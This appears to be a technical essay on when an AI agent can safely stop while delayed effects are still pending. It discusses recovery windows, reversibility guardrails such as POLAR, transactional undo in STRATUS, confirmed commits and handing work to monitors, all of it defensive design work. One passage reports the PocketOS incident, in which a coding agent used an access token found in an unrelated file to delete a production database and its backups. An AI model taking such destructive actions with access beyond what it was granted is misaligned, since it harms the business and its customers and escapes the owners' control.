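The first premise is true by definition, but the others can fail. An agent that only formats text may never cause a delayed effect, so a check at the end of its session would be enough. If a company will wipe a test server tomorrow, nobody needs to protect the server's data for next month.

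A developer could also make the third premise false by waking the agent every morning, as Bansal and colleagues did in their simulated business. The agent would then be the controller that stays. But someone has to make sure it wakes up. Recurring tasks in a Claude Code session expire after seven days, so a daily wake-up scheduled that way would end before day 20, when the quarterly report in the retention example fails.

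A control-invariant set is enough for the safety filter, and for a learned fallback policy such as ReGuard's, because the controller never stops. An agent that is about to stop needs either a set that is invariant without control or a different controller to take over.

"Safe" here can refer only to what the agent has changed compared with doing nothing, because no end state can guarantee that a database will never fail for an unrelated reason.

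The state an agent leaves behind could be acceptable if nothing is pending, if any damage can still be undone when someone finds it, if the change reverts unless someone confirms it, or if a named monitor takes over. An agent may meet different conditions for different effects of its work.

### Nothing is pending

Kramer and Magee (1990), in *The evolving philosophers problem*, studied how to change a program's structure while it runs. Their condition for doing this safely is called quiescence. For an agent, quiescence means that nothing the agent started is still pending.

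The state at 15:20 in the retention example is not quiescent, because the new setting will take effect at 02:00. The agent could change the number back to 365, but that would not free any disk space. It could also keep its session open until 02:00 and check the table afterwards, when the backup from 01:00 would still be available. Or it could run the cleanup job itself at 15:10.

If the agent ran the job itself, a check of the scheduler and the settings would find no unfinished deletion, but the rows would be gone. The report would still fail later, which the check could discover only if someone had recorded what the report needs. Quiescence therefore makes some of the damage happen during the session, which helps if the agent looks for it and can repair it, but it doesn't prevent damage.

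Taken literally, the condition also rules out every recurring job, because another run always follows. In *Tranquility*, Vandewoude, Ebraert and colleagues (2007) similarly argue that Kramer and Magee's condition, quiescence, is stricter than safe changes require and disrupts the running program too much. They propose a weaker condition.

The terminal set on the enlarged state already provides a weaker condition for agents. An agent may stop while effects are still pending, as with a 90-day retention period, if the constraints would still hold after each effect occurs.

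#### Scripts that nobody can predict

Applying either version of the condition requires predicting what each remaining job will do, which is impossible in general for arbitrary scripts. Suppose an agent leaves behind a script that runs some program and then deletes a table. The script deletes the table only if the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it will finish, so no check can correctly classify every such script.

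But a check doesn't have to accept every script. An agent's end state can be limited to jobs that are easy to judge, in one of two ways:

- **Time limits.** The operating system stops the script, and every process it has started, after an hour. Ash's two endless loops would then have ended by themselves. The script must not be able to create scheduled jobs, or it could get around the limit.
- **Restricted job types.** The agent may leave only jobs of a known form, such as "delete rows older than *n* days from this table". The check then only has to compare *n* with 90.

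A time limit doesn't control what a script does while it runs, so a script could still delete the table in its first minute. Restricting the job type controls what the job does, however long it runs. Both restrictions exclude some harmless scripts, just as a cautious terminal set excludes some states from which the car could have stopped.

### Damage can still be undone when someone finds it

An agent may leave effects pending that turn out to be harmful, provided that someone will notice in time to reverse them. Let *D* be the detection delay, *R* the time that the repair takes and *W* the recovery window. *D* and *W* both start when the damage occurs. The condition is

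*D* + *R* < *W*

In the retention example, the damage occurs at 02:00 on day 1. The report fails at 09:00 on day 20, so *D* is 19 days and 7 hours. The backup expires at 01:00 on day 15, so *W* is 13 days and 23 hours. The condition fails by more than five days even if the repair takes no time.

A row count at 03:00 on day 1 would reduce *D* to one hour and leave 13 days and 22 hours for the repair. A weekly count would also work, because it would reveal the loss within seven days and leave almost another seven. But whoever reads the count has to recognize the missing rows as damage. Someone who knows the agent was supposed to free disk space might take them as a sign of success.

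Railway, a company that hosts databases and other software, offers the three backup schedules in the table, which show how much depends on the delay. The time left to restore deleted rows varies because the last backup before the deletion may already be some days old. Even an older backup would contain all the rows deleted on day 1, since these were more than 30 days old.

| Schedule | Each backup kept for | Time left after the deletion | Enough for a delay of 19 days 7 hours? |
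|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | 5 to 6 days | No |
| Weekly | 27 days | 20 to 27 days | Yes, with at least 17 hours for the repair |
| Monthly | 89 days | 59 to 89 days | Yes |

If the agent had changed the setting just after a quarterly report, almost 91 days would have passed before the next report failed, and none of the three schedules would have covered that period.

*R* is also uncertain. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for one type of database, warns that a backup is unverified if nobody has restored it. If the restore fails, *R* has no upper limit, and a long recovery window does not help.

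#### A deletion that took its backups with it

A backup also doesn't help if the action destroys it. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* quotes an account by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. During a routine task, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token could also be used to delete volumes. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the command, which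 identifies the volume only by a string of letters and digits and so doesn't alone show whether the data are live.

Crane noticed the loss and alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But Railway stored a volume's backups in the same volume, so the command deleted them too. *D* was a matter of minutes, and as far as PocketOS could tell, *W* was zero.

Early reports described a lasting loss of data. Jacobs reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that a three-month-old backup was still usable but that the data since then were gone. According to *‘No warning, no confirmation’* in The Indian Express, PocketOS had restored a partial backup with significant gaps.

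Later accounts, however, report that the data was recovered. *Αδιανόητο* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, says that Railway's chief executive restored all of it within an hour on the evening of 26 April, from internal emergency backups that customers could not use. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* says the data came back "apparently in full".

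There was a recovery window, but the customer didn't know about it and couldn't use it. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Restoring the data also didn't undo the disruption on Saturday, when customers arrived to collect cars and rental firms had no access to their booking records.

The recovery window also depended on how someone deleted the volume. *Postgress volume lost*, a thread in Railway's support forum, concerns another deletion, on 13 April. A Railway employee explained there that the company kept volumes for 48 hours after a customer deleted them through its website, but that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. An agent that had read only about the 48-hour window could have wrongly concluded that its deletion was reversible.

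Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour recovery window. That would have been enough for PocketOS, which noticed the loss within minutes, but not for a company that notices a missing table after 19 days. A backup should therefore count toward this condition only if it will still exist when the loss is noticed and can't be deleted by the action itself or with the agent's credentials.

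### Requiring an inverse before the action

A guardrail can check for a way back before it lets an agent act. POLAR, which Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe, does this for agents that handle customer service requests. Before a call that changes something, it looks for an inverse sequence, a series of tool calls that would reverse the change. A person has to describe in advance how far each tool's effects can be reversed, using five tiers:

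| Tier | Meaning | Example | Score in approved sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another call restores the old value exactly | A pair of tools that set and unset the same value | 1.00 |
| T2 | The change can be reversed while a stated condition holds | Changing the bags on a flight reservation | 0.99 |
| T3 | Another call compensates for the change at some cost | Changing flights and paying the price difference | 0.81 or 0.855 |
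| T4 | The call uses up something irreplaceable | Using a single-use certificate | None, because it scores 0 |
| T5 | The effect leaves the system | Emailing a certificate | None, because it scores 0 |

For T3, the score is *w*(1 − *w*<sub>loss</sub>), where *w* is the person's confidence in the description and *w*<sub>loss</sub> is the size of the remaining loss. A confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.05 give 0.855. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step reduces the sequence's score to zero. POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the sequence's score is below 0.80.

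Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. Average task reward, measured from 0 to 1, improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models but fell for the two strongest. On retail tasks, it fell for five of the six models, by as much as 0.24.

The airline gains may not come from the search for inverses. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues removed all tiers except T1. The airline domain has no T1 tools, so this version blocked nearly every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of experiments. An agent that often makes wrong changes can benefit from almost any obstacle. Kang and colleagues also point out that task reward doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

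POLAR's main weakness with delayed effects is the time at which it looks for an inverse. The tested version compares the inverse with the present state of the database and never executes it. In the retention example, changing the number from 30 back to 365 is an exact inverse at 15:00, so a person describing the tool could reasonably put the tool in T1, and POLAR would let the change through. After 02:00, the same inverse still restores the number but not the deleted rows.

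The guardrail would instead have to look for an inverse that still works when someone discovers the damage. If a row count reveals the damage at 03:00 on day 1, someone can change the number back and restore the backup. If the first sign of damage is the failed report, no inverse works, because the backup has expired.

#### Messages that nobody can take back

Requiring reversibility may forbid too much, because an agent can never unsend a message. POLAR's results support this objection. Of the 1,745 calls it blocked, 833 had an effect outside the system. The retail calls it blocked most often were returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may legitimately want.

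But the condition *D* + *R* < *W* applies to damage, and a correct message to the right person does none. If a message might be wrong, someone has to decide whether to send it before it leaves. A person can approve it, or the mail system can hold it for ten minutes, giving the sender a short recovery window. Kang and colleagues built a version of POLAR that asks the user for confirmation instead of blocking the call, but their surviving records don't allow comparing the two versions' results.

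Asking for approval before irreversible calls might not interrupt much work, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of its agents' tool calls appear to be irreversible. But the retention change would not be among them, because it can still be undone when the agent makes it. Approval therefore works for effects that are clearly irreversible from the start, and delayed deletions need some other protection.

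### Undo for agents that repair systems

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, go further than POLAR by actually undoing failed work. STRATUS is a group of agents that detect, diagnose and repair failures in cloud services. It carries out repairs in transactions of up to 20 commands:

1. It records the state before the first command.
2. It runs the commands.
3. It compares the severity of the problem before and after. Severity is a weighted sum of active alerts, violated service agreements and unhealthy machines.
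4. If the system has not crashed and the severity is no higher than before, it keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes all of them.

The severity may rise during a transaction. For example, moving work away from a faulty machine may raise the severity from 12 to 18 and then lower it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. If a repair with a bad software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, STRATUS restores the earlier state, which returns the severity to 15. The severity between transactions therefore never exceeds its initial value. The proof assumes that every undo is exact and that only one agent changes the system at a time.

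To make undo possible, STRATUS either rejects actions it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult when an action affects other systems or data inside an application.

They tested the effect of undo on 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud, using GPT-4o:

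| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Up to nine retries, without undo | 3 of 13 |
| Up to nine retries, with undo | 9 of 13 |

The best of the other agents solved 6. Thirteen problems are too few for precise estimates, but the difference between 3 and 9 suggests that failed repairs often leave a system harder to fix. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. In eight cases, it exploited the fact that restarting removed the artificial faults, which might not work with real ones. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud reliability research, includes rollback of agent actions among practices supported mainly by evidence from code repositories and test systems.

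STRATUS also has a stopping rule, which requires that the original alert has cleared, user requests succeed and all components are healthy. If an alert had been raised about the full disk in the retention example, this rule would have kept STRATUS working at 15:20, because the rows still took up their space. Without an alert, the state at 15:20 would have satisfied the rule. The setting also would not have raised the severity, so STRATUS would have kept the change.

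Waiting longer before deciding whether to keep a change would be an improvement, but it would require a more selective kind of undo, such as putting back only the missing rows. Other people keep working in the meantime, so restoring the whole table to its state on day 0 would erase every row added since then. STRATUS avoids this by giving one agent exclusive control during a transaction, which is practical when the transaction is 20 commands long but not when it lasts 20 days.

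### The change reverts unless someone confirms it

Network engineers can lock themselves out of a router with a bad setting. On devices made by Juniper, they can guard against this by activating a new configuration provisionally with the command "commit confirmed". Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains that the device returns to the old configuration if nobody confirms the new one within a time limit, ten minutes by default. If the new setting has cut off the engineer's connection, the engineer can't confirm it, so the device restores access by itself.

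The timer runs on the device, so it still works if the engineer's computer is off. An agent would need the same arrangement, because a reminder inside its own session might never fire. Juniper's devices also return to the old configuration if another program forcibly ends the session before the change is confirmed. Juniper provides a command that shows when the next reversion is due, so a check for pending effects could find it.

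This protects the rows in the retention example only if the time limit is shorter than the 11 hours between the change and the deletion. Without confirmation, a one-hour limit returns the setting to 365 at 16:00 on day 0, and the job at 02:00 on day 1 deletes only rows older than a year. A 24-hour limit returns the setting to 365 at 15:00 on day 1, 13 hours after the rows have been deleted. Juniper's system accepts limits of up to 4,294,967,295 seconds, or about 136 years, so having a limit does not by itself ensure that a setting is restored in time.

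The confirmation matters as much as the limit. If the agent confirms the change at 15:20 because all tests passed, the change becomes permanent and the job deletes the rows. The confirmation should come from someone who knows something the tests don't cover. For example, the agent could tell the table's owner that the next cleanup will remove 335 days of rows and ask them to confirm this.

Automatic reversion gives people time to think about a change like the one to the retention setting, but it does not let them test it. An engineer can test a router change because a lost connection shows up at once and restoring the old configuration brings it back. The retention change has no visible effect before 02:00, so the person confirming it has to rely on a prediction. After 02:00 the effect is visible, but restoring the old setting no longer reverses it.

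A lease is a similar arrangement that grants a permission or a setting for a limited time, and the holder has to keep renewing it. A program can use Juniper's confirmed commit as a lease by repeatedly postponing the deadline. When an agent's session ends, the renewals stop and the setting lapses, even if no one notices that the agent has gone.

A lease suits temporary changes, such as opening a port in a firewall during a repair, but it can cause harm if the old state is more dangerous than the new one. For example, if an agent has removed a stolen password from a system, the password should not start working again just because nobody renewed the change. And if the server's disk was about to fill up, returning to the 365-day retention period would bring that problem back.

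### A named monitor takes over

If a person or program keeps watching after the agent stops and can intervene, the agent can stop in any state that this monitor can keep safe, even if that state would not be safe by itself.

In staged rollouts, companies apply a change to a small part of the system, monitor it for a while, and then extend the change to the next part. This fails if the monitoring ends before the effect appears. In the Azure outage of October 2025, the system waited about a minute between stages, but the crash took about five minutes to appear.

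Suppose the company in the retention example has such a table in each of ten regions, each with a cleanup job that runs at 02:00. The agent changes the first region's setting at 15:00, and a monitor determines when the agent moves on to the next region.

| Wait between regions | What the monitor checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Row counts | All ten settings have changed by midnight, and all ten tables lose their old rows at 02:00 |
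| 12 hours | Errors | No errors appear, and the last setting changes at 03:00 on day 5, well before any report fails |
| 12 hours | Row counts | The monitor finds the first loss before the second region changes, and nine tables keep their rows |

A monitor that relied on the report to detect the problem would have to wait for the next report after each stage. The first wait would be almost 20 days and each later one about 91, so a rollout to all ten regions would take about two years. Measuring something closer to the damage would be much faster.

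The agent therefore has to leave instructions on what to watch, how long to watch it and what to do if something goes wrong. In *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026) propose a system for computer networks that would keep such information. They note that an agent may apply only part of a change or act on outdated information while the service continues to look healthy. Their design derives a profile for each service that lists what the system must check, record, recover and audit. It also stores the information needed for recovery so that it isn't lost when the agent's session ends. They also propose a method for validating the design.

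The instructions for the retention change could be short: count the rows after the 02:00 job, tell the table's owner if more than one day of rows has disappeared, and restore the backup unless the owner approves the loss. A scheduled program could count the rows, and a named person could make the decision. Another language-model agent might be less reliable for that decision, since the agents in Bansal and colleagues' simulation often failed to act on problems they had described correctly.

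A monitor can detect the loss of rows from the row count without knowing whether they are used for a quarterly report, an audit or an analyst's private spreadsheet. This matters because no list of data consumers is certain to be complete, and the monitor can't warn consumers that nobody knows about. But an owner who has never heard of the report may approve the deletion, so it is safer to keep the rows recoverable for some time even after approval.

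### A safer end to the retention task

The agent could combine these conditions without knowing about the report. It could leave the retention period at 365 days and schedule a nightly job that moves rows older than 30 days to cheaper storage, where they expire after another 100 days. The first run would free as much disk space as the original change. If the job didn't run, the rows would stay in the table, and the only harm would be a full disk.

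The report on day 20 would still fail, because its program would look for the rows in the old place. But whoever investigated the failure could put the rows back if the agent had left the table's owner a note about where they were. PocketOS's data also existed somewhere, but the company didn't know that and couldn't get at them for two days.

The 100-day storage period is based on the reporting cycle. If someone uses the data at least once every 91 days, they will notice any loss within 91 days, which leaves nine days to repair it. The agent needs only an upper limit on the time between uses, not a list of the people and programs that use the table. For an annual report, the storage period would have to exceed a year. If an analyst opens the table only once in several years, the company may not be able to afford a long enough storage period and would have to decide whether to accept the loss.

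Keeping a copy is also wrong if the deletion is meant to remove personal data that the company is no longer allowed to hold. Such a deletion must be final, so the owner of the data has to approve it before the job runs.
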